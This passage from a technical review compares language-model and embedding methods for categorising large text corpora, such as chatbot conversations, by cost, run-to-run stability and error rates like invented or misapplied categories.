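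High scores on standard benchmarks don't answer the question either. For one widely used benchmark, *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) clusters Reddit posts, Stack Exchange posts and news articles with instructions that all ask for "the topic or theme". A model can do well on these tasks without being able to group texts by anything else. Some newer evaluations are broader. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, for example, covers location, language, intent and emotion as well as topic.

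None of these studies compares a current instruction-following embedding with a current proposer and assigner on the same texts. Their scores aren't comparable either, because Wang and colleagues used macro F1 and Luo and Chatziafratis used the V-measure. A fair comparison would also have to update Propose-Assign-Select, which used GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small assigner for its main results and gained 14 points on style when the researchers replaced them. The gap between the approaches on goals such as location has probably narrowed since 2023, but nobody has measured by how much.

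## What does each approach cost?

A language model that writes and checks descriptions must read much more text than one that only names finished clusters. Nakashima and colleagues found that, on software faults, TnT-LLM cost 8 to 49 times as much as CLIMB, which clusters embeddings first, and took 15 to 40 times as long, depending on the language model. Their largest corpus had only 1,946 items. The approaches scale differently, so these ratios don't apply to a corpus of 100,000 texts.

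### How the number of calls grows

Clustering a corpus of $N$ texts by their embeddings requires running an embedding model once per text and then k-means, which needs only arithmetic. A language model then names the $k$ clusters, with one call per cluster. Doubling the corpus doubles the number of embeddings but adds no naming calls, unless the analyst also wants more clusters.

k-LLMmeans sometimes replaces a cluster's centre with the embedding of a summary written by a language model. The model writes $k$ summaries at each of $s$ steps, which takes $sk$ calls. With five steps, Diaz-Rodriguez used 90 calls for the benchmark with the fewest clusters and 750 for the one with the most. The other methods he lists used between 892 and 4,650 calls on the same benchmarks. He puts the cost at under $1 per benchmark with GPT-4o, compared with $18 to $25 for methods that rely more heavily on language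 models.

The number of calls is fixed only for a single batch of texts. His version for streams of new texts processed 205,943 posts in 22 batches, with 35 clusters and five steps per batch, for a reported maximum of 3,850 calls. The number of calls therefore grows with the length of the stream, but only by about one call for every 53 posts.

For Clio, a model gives one answer per text for each facet it extracts, then needs $k$ calls to name the clusters and some more to build the hierarchy. TnT-LLM needs $n_1$ summaries, one taxonomy revision for each batch of $b$ summaries, and $n_2$ labels to train the classifier. None of these numbers depends on $N$, because the classifier sorts the remaining texts from their embeddings. Nakashima and colleagues used only TnT-LLM's taxonomy phase and applied it to every item. To build further layers, the model also had to assign the items to categories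 before dividing each category, which probably explains part of the high cost they found.

Propose-Assign-Select judges each text once against each candidate description. With $N$ texts and $J$ candidates, one round takes $NJ$ judgments and about $J/8$ calls to the proposer.

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 conversations. It assumes 1,000 clusters for the methods that use k-means, five summary steps, 30 candidate descriptions, and the sample sizes from the original TnT-LLM experiment.

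| Approach | Embeddings of texts | Calls to a language model | Calls for 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with named clusters | $N$ | $k$ | 1,000 |
| k-LLMmeans | $N$ | $sk$ | 5,000 |
| TnT-LLM | $N$ | $n_1 + n_1/b + n_2$ | about 54,000 |
| Clio, one facet | $N$ | $N + k$, plus the hierarchy | at least 101,000 |
| Propose-Assign-Select, one round | none | $NJ + J/8$ | about 3 million |

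How long a method takes depends on how many of its calls can run at the same time, not just on the total number. All 3 million judgments are independent, so they can run in parallel. TnT-LLM's revisions have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the taxonomy the previous one produced.

### The bill for 100,000 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81. They assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, a 300-token prompt, one facet with 100-token answers, and 100 conversations per cluster.

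| Step | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the facet question | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Naming 1,000 clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |

The estimate for naming looks too low. It allows 1,000 input tokens per cluster, enough for ten summaries, but Clio's naming prompt contains 100 summaries. At that length, naming takes at least 10 million input tokens and costs $30.75, which brings the total to about $76. The hierarchy must also cost more than six cents, because 18,000 tokens aren't enough to include the names and descriptions of 1,000 clusters even once. The estimate also omits embeddings. Still, $76 is less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

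This estimate for Propose-Assign-Select assumes that the instructions and the description add 100 tokens to each conversation and that the answer is one token. With 30 candidates, the number Wang and colleagues used in their benchmarks, one matrix takes 3.3 billion input tokens and 3 million output tokens. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens in 2024, so the matrix would have cost about $829, or 11 times the corrected figure for Clio. Nearly all of that cost comes from reading every conversation 30 times.

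The full method has five rounds. If each round adds 30 descriptions and the assigner checks them all against the whole corpus, the cost rises to about $4,100. The final step, in which the assigner picks one of the selected descriptions for each text, adds about $30.

TnT-LLM would have been the cheapest of the three. At 1,500 tokens per labelling prompt, 48,000 labels from Claude 3 Haiku cost about $19. The summaries add about $2, and the revisions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, add about $1. k-LLMmeans can be expensive on long texts. With 1,000 clusters and ten conversations per prompt, its 5,000 calls would cost about $158 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because its prompts contain full conversations rather than the summaries used in Clio's naming step.

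These are 2024 prices, so the token counts are more useful than the dollar totals. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the current prices per million tokens of a small model, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ those of the larger model that names Clio's clusters. Then, leaving out Clio's hierarchy,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Clio} &\approx 130\,p_{\text{in}} + 10\,p_{\text{out}} + 10\,q_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,q_{\text{out}}, \\
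\text{one matrix} &\approx 3300\,p_{\text{in}} + 3\,p_{\text{out}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the small model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the larger one $3 and $15, Clio costs about $211 and one matrix $3,315. Models that reason before answering cost more because developers generally charge for the reasoning as output. With 200 tokens of reasoning per judgment, the matrix would need another 600 million output tokens, which would have added $750 even at Claude 3 Haiku's price.

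### Reading each conversation fewer times

The simplest way to save money is to ask about all 30 descriptions in one prompt. If each description takes 20 tokens and the 30 answers take 100 in total, the matrix costs about $55 at the 2024 prices instead of $829. But the judgments are no longer independent. The model may compare the descriptions with one another or favour those in certain positions, and adding a description could change the answers about the others. An analyst can measure these effects by having the model judge a few hundred texts both ways.

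The model can also judge each description separately without processing the conversation 30 times. If the prompt puts the conversation before the description, software can store the model's computations for the conversation and reuse them for each description. Wang and colleagues put the description first, so this would require reversing the order in their prompt.

The assigner could also read summaries instead of conversations. Summarising everything once costs $45, and 3 million judgments of 200 tokens each cost about $154, for a total of about $199. As with Clio and TnT-LLM, anything the summaries leave out is lost.

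### Judging only a sample

A sample of the texts is enough to select descriptions, because it can be used to estimate what share of the corpus each description fits and how much the descriptions overlap. For a description that fits 5% of the corpus, a random sample of 2,000 texts gives a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Checking 30 descriptions against this sample takes 60,000 judgments and costs about $17. The assigner can then check only the selected descriptions against the whole corpus. For eight descriptions, this costs about $221 if it checks them separately and $35 if it checks them together.

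Sampling and joint prompts can therefore reduce the total to about $51, close to Clio's original estimate. So most of the extra cost of Propose-Assign-Select comes from how the judgments are made, and an analyst can avoid much of that cost while still writing the descriptions first.

Sampling loses information about uncommon categories. If a description fits one text in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two matching texts, and about 14% of such samples would contain none. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only 400 texts from each corpus in their open-ended tests.

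### Using a smaller model

Wang and colleagues warn that their method works best with GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which could be expensive on a large corpus. They tested Flan-T5-XL, the small model that assigned texts to clusters in their main benchmarks, on DBpedia encyclopaedia entries by giving it the correct description of each class. It almost never accepted a text from the wrong class, but on average it recognised only 61% of the texts that belonged to a class. It found 99% of the athletes and 26% of the artists.

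These mistakes would badly distort a count of how common each category is. They could also undo some of the saving, because texts that the assigner wrongly leaves out go back to the proposer in the next round. The instruction to answer "no" when uncertain probably contributed to the low recall, so the model's size may not be the only cause.

Newer small models may do better. For TaxCE, Amazon's system for customer feedback, Mukku and colleagues tested how well models running on local hardware could extract the passages a company could act on. Two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters reached F1 scores of 85 and 86 while processing 30 to 36 texts per second. At 30 per second, one pass through 100,000 texts would take just under an hour, and 3 million judgments would take about 28 hours. Extracting passages is a different task from judging descriptions, so the speed and accuracy are only rough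 guides.

Mukku and colleagues use larger models to build the taxonomy because this step takes fewer calls and the open-source models they tested scored 2 to 4 points lower. *TaxoAdapt* (2025), a method for building taxonomies of research papers, divides the work similarly, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to classify papers and GPT-4o-mini for other steps.

### Training a classifier

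For 100,000 conversations, training a classifier on a labelled sample, as Wan and colleagues did, saves only a modest amount because their sample of 48,000 is nearly half the corpus. Labelling every conversation with Claude 3 Haiku would cost about $39, compared with about $19 for the sample. For 5 million conversations, the number in Microsoft's *Semantic Telemetry* project, labelling everything would cost about $1,900, while labelling the sample would still cost about $19.

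The classifier can miss uncommon categories, as well as distinctions the embeddings don't contain. Its decisions are also harder to check than a judgment about a written description. If the analyst changes the taxonomy, the language model has to label the sample again.

### Checking the results by hand

Human checking can cost more than running the models. To validate Clio, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 200 summaries, 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, and 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader categories. Wang and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.05 for each choice between two short descriptions, which they estimated was about $12 an hour. At $0.05 per judgment, having one person check the 5,904 conversation assignments would cost about $295, or six times the original estimate for running Clio.

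Full conversations take longer to read. A conversation of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, might take three minutes. In the test of TnT-LLM's classifiers, three people read each of 400 conversations. If those conversations were that long, the reading would take 60 hours and cost $720 at $12 an hour, and specialists would charge more. The sample size needed for a given margin of error barely depends on the size of the corpus, so checking makes up a larger share of the cost for small corpora.

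Building a taxonomy entirely by hand takes much longer. Nakashima and colleagues cite researchers who spent 328 person-hours on two taxonomies of errors in 687 pieces of code, or nearly half an hour per piece.

### Changing the goal

An analyst rarely gets the goal right on the first attempt, so the work of starting again also matters. With general-purpose embeddings, the analyst can reuse the embeddings for any goal and repeat only the $k$ naming calls. But these embeddings ignore the goal, so only the names of the groups will change. An instruction-tuned embedding model has to process every text again with the new instruction.

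For each new goal, Clio needs a new facet answer for every conversation, at about $45 in the example, plus new embeddings and cluster names. TnT-LLM needs new summaries, a new taxonomy and new labels, for about $22, although its classifier can reuse the embeddings of the conversations. Propose-Assign-Select needs a new matrix, at $829, because judgments about the old descriptions don't apply to the new ones. Using it to try ten goals on the full corpus, with one round each, would therefore cost about $8,300.

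Rerunning the selection step on the existing matrix takes no new judgments, while adding or rewording one description takes 100,000 and costs about $28. Nakashima and colleagues recommend testing a method on a subset first to gauge the taxonomy's complexity and the method's cost. A trial of Propose-Assign-Select on 500 conversations with 30 descriptions would take 15,000 judgments and cost about $4, so an analyst could afford to reword the goal many times before running the method on the whole corpus.

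## How stable are the categories from run to run?

Even with the same texts and goal, a second run may produce different categories. This matters most to an analyst who compares results over time. If one month's report shows twice as many flattering replies as the previous month's, the chatbot may have changed, or the method may just have divided the replies differently.

### Three kinds of change

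Sometimes only the wording of a category changes between runs. One run might describe replies 5 and 6 as "declines to help" and the next as "refuses the request", but the group is the same. An analyst can usually ignore this, although software that matches categories by name may count it as a real difference.

In other cases the categories keep their meaning, but texts move between them. This can easily happen when a text fits more than one description. Wang and colleagues give the example of a news story about an agreement between Germany and the United States to build a new embassy, which fits both "is related to real estate development" and "is related to international politics". They consider politics more appropriate, but a model that has to pick one may choose differently from run to run. Reply 3 could likewise be placed in either accepted false claims or overpraise.

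The set of categories can also change. One run might have separate categories for accepting false claims and for overpraise, while another has a single category for telling users what they want to hear. Both sets are sensible, but their counts aren't comparable.

### The adjusted Rand index

Suppose two runs use the same three descriptions, but the first puts reply 3 with the accepted false claims and the second puts it with the overpraise.

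| | Groups | Pairs of replies in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Run one | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 5–6 |
| Run two | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 |

The adjusted Rand index compares these pairs. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the number of pairs that each run puts together, $r_{12}$ the number that both runs put together, and $P$ the number of possible pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{r_{12} - r_1 r_2 / P}{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2) - r_1 r_2 / P}.$$

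The term $r_1 r_2 / P$ is the number of shared pairs to expect if the groups kept their sizes but their members were random. Here it is $4 \times 3 / 15 = 0.8$, so the index is

$$\frac{2 - 0.8}{3.5 - 0.8} \approx 0.44.$$

This score is a little under halfway from chance level (0) to identical groupings (1). The correction for chance makes a large difference. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that are together in both runs or apart in both. It is 12/15, or 0.80, in this example, but assigning members at random would give 0.64 on average.

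The adjusted index doesn't depend on group names, so a change of wording alone leaves it at 1. However, it doesn't distinguish between texts that moved and categories that changed. If run two had merged the first two categories, giving {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, the index would be 0.59. That is higher than 0.44, even though the set of categories is different. An analyst therefore needs to read the descriptions as well.

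### Where the variation comes from

| Approach | Source of variation | How it changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Random start | Different provisional means can lead to different final groups |
| K-means | Number of groups, $k$ | A different $k$ splits or merges groups |
| K-means | Embedding model | A different model changes the distances between texts |
| Written descriptions | Texts sampled | The proposer is unlikely to describe something missing from its sample |
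| Written descriptions | Batch order | In TnT-LLM, later batches revise categories that came from earlier ones |
| Written descriptions | Prompt wording | A paraphrase can change both the proposals and the yes-or-no answers |
| Written descriptions | Sampling temperature | A higher setting makes the model choose less likely words more often |
| Written descriptions | Model version | A new version may propose or judge differently |

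Hybrids such as Clio can vary from run to run because of both the language model and the clustering. If the model phrases its facet answers differently in a second run, the embeddings that k-means clusters will also differ.

The categories k-means finds can depend heavily on its random start. In the two-dimensional example, k-means could stop at a grouping by subject or at one by behaviour. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is −0.5, which means they agree less than expected by chance.

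An analyst can easily remove this variation by fixing the seed (the number that determines the random start). With the same embeddings and the same $k$, k-means should then return the same groups every time, even if they are bad groups. Running k-means from many starting points and keeping the result with the lowest total would reliably give the grouping by subject, which is useless to someone looking for sycophancy. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes a similar point about LDA, the word-count method. Researchers often take repeated topics as evidence that they have found the true ones, so the paper proposes a measure that also includes accuracy on simulated data with known topics.

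Language models are harder to make repeatable. Wan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 for TnT-LLM's first taxonomy, 0.2 for updates and 0 for the other prompts, and raised it by 0.1 whenever an answer failed a format check. A temperature of 0 throughout would reduce the variation but might not eliminate it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) cites studies in which hosted models gave different answers to the same request even on settings that should have made them deterministic.

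### Changed prompts and unbalanced data

Wang and colleagues averaged their benchmark scores for Propose-Assign-Select over three random seeds but didn't report the spread, so it isn't clear how much the runs differed. To test whether the scores depended on the exact wording of the prompts, they extensively paraphrased the proposer's prompt and then the assigner's. The table shows macro F1 in percent.

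| Corpus and goal | Original prompts | New proposer prompt | New assigner prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| DBpedia, topic | 71 | 72 | 63 |
| *New York Times*, topic | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| *New York Times*, location | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Synthetic corpus, topic | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Synthetic corpus, language | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Synthetic corpus, writing style | 31 | 28 | 29 |

They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the prompts. Their main comparison holds up, since every version beats the embedding methods by a wide margin on location and language. But the new assigner prompt lowered the DBpedia score by 8 points and raised the *Times* locations score by 6, even though the model has the same question to answer in both versions, with an instruction to favour "no" when in doubt. Without the spread between seeds, we can't tell how much of each change came from the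 wording.

These scores are also only indirect evidence of stability, because two runs can both score 71 while making different mistakes.

A second test made the DBpedia classes uneven in size. The researchers removed half the texts from 7 of the 14 classes, then half of what remained from 3 of those 7. Over three random versions of this corpus, Propose-Assign-Select lost 8 to 12 points and k-means on INSTRUCTOR embeddings lost 10 to 14. Neither approach was clearly more robust, and both lost a lot even though the imbalance was fairly mild, with the smallest classes keeping a quarter of their texts. In a third test, the researchers removed nearly all the texts from four classes and kept the rest as noise. Neither method lost more than 3 points.

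### The best of ten runs

Wan and colleagues kept the best of ten runs for both TnT-LLM and k-means, so their comparison doesn't show what a typical run would produce. If run quality were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten would on average be about 8 points better than a typical run. An analyst who runs either method once will probably get a weaker result than the published one.

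The researchers also chose the best run differently for each approach. For TnT-LLM, a language model compared the taxonomies using validation summaries and the use case. For k-means, the researchers used the silhouette coefficient, which is high when vectors lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. This coefficient doesn't depend on the goal, so the researchers could easily have passed over a k-means run that captured intent better than the other nine.

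### Repeated runs in 2025 and 2026

*AgentGrad* (2026), which presents a method for improving the prompts of multi-agent systems, measures repeatability directly. In this method, a language model groups pieces of feedback on individual examples. Five runs on the same feedback had an adjusted Rand index of 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another. These scores are well above chance, but close to the score in the six-reply example, where one reply moved.

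For methods that cluster embeddings, *TriTopic* (2026) reports that the index between runs of standard implementations is about 0.72. That figure comes from researchers promoting a rival method and was measured on different texts, so it doesn't establish that clustering embeddings gives more stable categories.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a language model grouped solutions to mathematical problems by their approach, and the researchers checked whether the groups changed when the model saw only some of the solutions. They report a plain Rand index of 88%, which looks better than it is because the plain index can be high when the adjusted index is modest. They also point out that a method could be perfectly consistent by putting every solution in one group.

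Agreement between people and a model gives a rough standard for judging agreement between runs. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, had people and GPT-5.4 independently categorise 903 survey answers from doctoral students. The adjusted Rand index between them averaged 0.61 for specific codes and 0.54 for broader themes. The paper also reports an "internal consistency" of 0.76 for GPT-5.4, but this measures agreement between the model's codes and its own themes, not between repeated runs.

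Nakashima and colleagues ran TnT-LLM and CLIMB, which clusters embeddings first, five times with each of five language models. They scored how similar each taxonomy's structure was to the human one on a 100-point scale. Depending on the model, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 22 points for TnT-LLM and by 2 to 10 points for CLIMB. CLIMB also produced the same number of categories every time with four of the five models, as expected when the analyst fixes the number of clusters. Neither method was consistently steadier in how many human categories it recovered.

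This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but it covers only one dataset of 81 items. It still shows that relying on a single run is risky. The two methods' average structure scores differed by 7.3 points, and with four of the five models, TnT-LLM's scores varied by more than that between runs.

The largest differences between runs come from Bagal and colleagues, who asked current models to list the main themes in customer feedback. Their measure, theme churn, is

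$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in two runs and $M$ is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with only two in common have a churn of 0.6. On 100 records, Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest model to return enough valid answers, with a churn of 0.616. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest, at 0.877.

Some of this churn is probably a change of wording. The researchers matched themes by the similarity of their names' embeddings, so the same theme under a very different name counts as new. In a fresh set of runs on the 100 records, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.552 at the standard similarity threshold, 0.357 at a looser one and 0.812 at a stricter one. Two of the three questions also asked for only the top three or top five themes, so a theme that slipped from fifth place to sixth counted as lost. The result is a reason to be cautious about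 asking a model for a quick list of themes. A method that builds a complete taxonomy may be more stable.

*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) found much more stable categories on a narrower task. Its system builds a taxonomy of reasoning patterns that distinguish one AI model from another. Five runs with different seeds produced 93 patterns. When the researchers grouped similar patterns, most groups included patterns from at least four runs, and only one group came from a single run. The runs had much less in common during the first five updates, so part of the stability came from continuing to revise the taxonomy with more examples. The narrow purpose probably helped too, because it gave the model a clear criterion for keeping or discarding patterns.

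### Making the categories more stable

The simplest remedy is to stop rewriting the descriptions once they are good enough. Bagal and colleagues tested a system that answers questions from a stored taxonomy and stored labels for each record. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, its churn was 0.104, compared with 0.765 when the model reread all the records. The number of records in each matching theme never changed. The prompt that produced the 0.765 figure already told the model to use standard labels and stable boundaries, so prompting alone was not enough.

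Much of this improvement is built in, because the system looks up categories and labels instead of creating them. The researchers acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back, and that a stable answer can still be wrong. Frozen descriptions also can't cover behaviour that appears later, so an analyst should watch for a growing share of texts that fit none of them.

The assigner can still vary after the descriptions are frozen, so the analyst should also keep its prompt and model version fixed. If either has to change, the analyst should relabel a sample of old texts. If the assigner can give a text more than one label, reply 3 can stay in both of its categories instead of moving between them.

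Pooling proposals from several runs makes the descriptions less dependent on luck. Suppose a single run has a 50% chance of proposing some category. Two single runs will then match, with both including the category or both omitting it, only half the time. If the analyst pools five independent runs, the chance that at least one proposes it is about 97%, and two such pools will match about 94% of the time. Propose-Assign-Select suits pooling well because it already selects from a long list. To limit the extra computation, the analyst can merge near-duplicates first and check the remaining candidates on a sample.

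Keeping only the categories that recur in most runs would remove rare ones. A category that applies to one text in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200 texts.

An analyst can measure the remaining variation before processing the whole corpus. Nakashima and colleagues tested variability on only one dataset because five runs on everything would have cost about $2,307. Running the previous section's $4 trial of Propose-Assign-Select five times on the same 500 conversations would cost about $20. The analyst could then check whether a change in next month's counts is larger than the differences between those runs.

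## How often are categories invented, too broad or misapplied?

A category can appear in every run and still be wrong. The model may have invented it, meaning that the texts don't support it (often called a hallucinated category). Judging by the limited evidence, though, it is more common for a real category to have too broad a name or contain the wrong texts.

### Four errors and where they arise

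| Error | Stage | Example from the six chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented category | Proposing | "Threatens the user", which fits none of the replies |
| False detail in a summary | Summarising | A summary of reply 5 has the chatbot recommending a dose, when it declined to |
| Label too broad | Proposing or naming | "Is polite", as the name for the group of refusals |
| Misapplied description | Assigning | A model puts reply 5 under "accepts a false claim" |

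Errors in summaries can lead to an invented category. If several summaries describe refusals as advice, k-means may group them, and a model will then name the cluster something like "gives advice on doses". The name fits the summaries, so nobody will notice the mistake without reading the conversations. Propose-Assign-Select avoids this problem if both the proposer and the assigner read the original texts.

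A description can also be true of the texts but irrelevant to the goal. When Wang and colleagues asked for types of argument against spanking, one of the categories was "employs rhetorical questions". Some of the arguments may well do this, but it isn't a type of argument. The proposer's prompt includes "is a rhetorical question" as an example of a well-formed description, which may be where the category came from.

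### Empty categories and mixed clusters

Checking every text against every description exposes an invented category, because few or no texts match it. K-means has no such check, because a cluster with a bad name still contains texts.

The more likely fault with k-means is a mixed cluster whose name describes only the majority of its members. Suppose 5% of the conversations in a cluster are about something else. If a model names the cluster from ten random members, the sample has a 60% chance of including none of that 5%. With 50 members the chance falls to 8%, but the sample will typically include only two or three, and the model will probably choose a name that fits the other 47. Whatever the sample size, the unrelated conversations stay in the cluster. If membership instead depended on fitting a written description, an accurate assigner would leave them out.

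Samples from the middle of a cluster are even less informative, because texts close to the mean are also close to one another. The choice of algorithm matters too. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from book reviews with HDBSCAN, which leaves out sentences that belong to no cluster. K-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, so its clusters may well be more mixed.

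The check against every text may fail to catch a proposer's mistake if the assigner makes the same one. Suppose some users say that Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire, and the chatbot agrees. This is true, but a proposer that wrongly treats it as false might write the category "accepts false claims about historical dates". An assigner that makes the same error would then put all these replies in the category, which would make it look well supported. Wang and colleagues used models from different developers for the two roles, which makes a shared mistake less likely. In TnT-LLM's best version, GPT-4 both wrote the categories and assigned the conversations.

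### Do people agree with the descriptions?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested how well descriptions matched the texts in their clusters, using their 12 open-ended corpora. Crowdworkers saw a text and two descriptions, one from the text's own cluster and one from a cluster that didn't contain it, and chose the description more closely related to the text. The majority of three workers chose correctly 80% of the time for Propose-Assign-Select, 71% for k-means on INSTRUCTOR embeddings, and 56% for LDA.

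Guessing would give 50%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. If the workers found some texts clear and guessed on the rest, then 60%, 42% and 12% of the texts were clear, respectively.

The comparison also favours Propose-Assign-Select in two ways. First, workers saw its clusters described by short phrases, while the other methods' clusters came with five keywords each. Keywords can work well on easy texts (they scored 80% for INSTRUCTOR and 76% for LDA on the English part of the synthetic corpus), but they are probably harder to interpret on messier ones. Second, Propose-Assign-Select was tested only on texts that its assigner had accepted, whereas K-means and LDA put every text in a cluster, including texts that fit none.

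The test also can't detect a label that is too broad. A worker who has to choose between "is polite" and "declines to help" for the reply about the poem will choose "is polite", because the other label is false.

### Losses at each stage of Propose-Assign-Select

Wang and colleagues also tested each stage separately on encyclopaedia entries from DBpedia. The small assigner found 99% of the athletes but only 26% of the artists. For 13 of the 14 classes, it rejected practically every text from the other classes. For the remaining class, natural places, it rejected 97%.

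Although the assigner correctly rejected 97% of the texts outside "natural place", about half of the texts it put in that category were wrong, assuming the classes are equal in size. There are then 13 times as many texts outside the class as inside it, so the 3% it wrongly accepted are almost as many texts as the 41% of natural places it found. The same rate of false acceptances does more damage in smaller categories.

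To test the proposer, the researchers generated 128 descriptions and, for each class, found the description that fit the largest share of its texts. They then repeated this with only the descriptions that the selection step had kept. The table shows some of the classes from one run.

| Class | Best proposed description | Share of class | Best selected description | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
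| Natural place | geography | 97% | botany | 36% |
| Village | geography | 98% | language | 67% |
| Artist | entertainment | 79% | music | 38% |
| Film | entertainment | 100% | film | 97% |
| Average of all 14 | | 80% | | 61% |

For *New York Times* article topics, the average fell from 86% to 69%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selection step could be improved, because better descriptions were available.

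Some of this drop is harmless or even desirable. Broad descriptions score higher on this measure, and "entertainment" scores well partly because it also covers albums and books. Replacing it with "film" lowers the score by three points but gives a much better category. Losing "geography" is harmful, however, because it leaves the user with no good category for natural places. Its replacement also looks misapplied, because it is hard to believe that a third of the entries on rivers, lakes and mountains are about botany.

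Asking for too many clusters makes the problem worse. The method had to select 14 descriptions, but on average only ten were the best match for any class. When the researchers replaced the fixed number with a small penalty for each description, the method selected eight, and the average share over three runs fell only from 62% to 59%. Several of the 14 categories therefore contributed very little, even though texts supported them.

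### Too many labels in TnT-LLM

GPT-4 made the opposite mistake to the small assigner. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 label 400 English conversations from 2023, first with a single primary category and then with every category that applied. The table shows Cohen's kappa for agreement between GPT-4 and the human consensus, alongside the average kappa between two humans.

| Task | Two humans | GPT-4 and human consensus |
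|---|---|---|
| Primary intent | 0.559 | 0.572 |
| Primary domain | 0.624 | 0.695 |
| All intents | 0.427 | 0.271 |
| All domains | 0.467 | 0.102 |

In the last two rows, two sets of labels count as agreeing only if they are identical, so one extra label causes a mismatch. GPT-4 added many extra labels. For domains, its precision was 44% and its recall 75%, so it applied about 1.7 labels for every one the humans applied. For intents, the ratio was about 1.4.

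GPT-4 was therefore good at choosing the best category but bad at recognising when a category didn't apply. This matters because earlier sections recommended counting behaviours from yes-or-no answers. If an assigner wrongly accepts as many categories as GPT-4 did here, the counts will be far too high, and if it wrongly rejects as many as Flan-T5 did, they will be too low. TnT-LLM gets all the labels from one prompt instead of judging each description separately, so its results may not carry over exactly to yes-or-no answers.

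Many of the disagreements about the primary label were between neighbouring categories, such as "fact-based information seeking" and "clarification and concept explanation". GPT-4 also used "software development and hardware issues" more readily than the humans. Such disagreements may come from the descriptions rather than from errors by the assigner, since readers must decide borderline cases themselves when a description doesn't settle them. Wan and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find descriptions that need rewriting.

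### Why coverage was 66% in one system and over 99.5% in the other

On the 12 open-ended corpora, the eight descriptions selected for each corpus covered an average of 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts fit exactly one description. TnT-LLM's categories covered more than 99.5% of the Bing Copilot conversations. This difference doesn't show that TnT-LLM's categories were much better, because the two systems use different questions to match texts to categories.

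The assigner in Propose-Assign-Select outputs "no" when uncertain, so a text that partly fits all eight descriptions can get a "no" for each. In TnT-LLM, the model picks the best category from the whole list, or "Other" if none is suitable, so it would probably put the same text in the closest category.

If the only categories are "accepts a false claim" and "declines to help", a strict assigner would put the reply that calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece in neither, leaving it uncovered. A model that picks the best label might well choose the first, because the chatbot is at least telling the user something untrue and pleasant. Coverage would then be 100%, but one description would be misapplied.

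The categories also differed. TnT-LLM had more, including broad ones such as "general digital support". Wang and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions with a clarification and an example, which are harder for a text to match.

Wang and colleagues consider low coverage a key limitation of their method, but argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into an incoherent cluster. This is a fair point, although the 66% doesn't show how many of the missing texts fit no cluster and how many the assigner overlooked. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) similarly argues for giving poorly matching articles an "Other" category. TnT-LLM had that option but rarely used it, so offering "Other" doesn't by itself prevent forced assignments.

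### Errors in Clio's summaries and labels

Tamkin and colleagues warned in 2024 that Clio's summaries could contain invented details or misreadings of slang and sarcasm. They also warned that a diverse cluster might get a label that is too broad or overemphasises some of its topics. They recommend treating Clio's output as a source of leads to investigate, and Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

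Reviewers judged 93 of 100 summaries of random conversations accurate, and 98 of 100 summaries of conversations that safety systems had flagged. With a sample this small, the true error rate for random conversations could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

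Summaries can also change the meaning slightly. In one example from WildChat, a user wants a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the summary refers to "digital marketing". The request still ends up in a suitable cluster, about captions for social media, but an analyst counting how many people ask about video would miss it.

Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of clusters of random conversations and 96% of clusters of flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters usually described the type of harm too generically. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there, though the mismatch was often subtle. The paper illustrates this check with summaries, so the reviewers may have compared titles with summaries instead of conversations. If they did, the 3% leaves out conversations that were in the wrong cluster because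 of a bad summary.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

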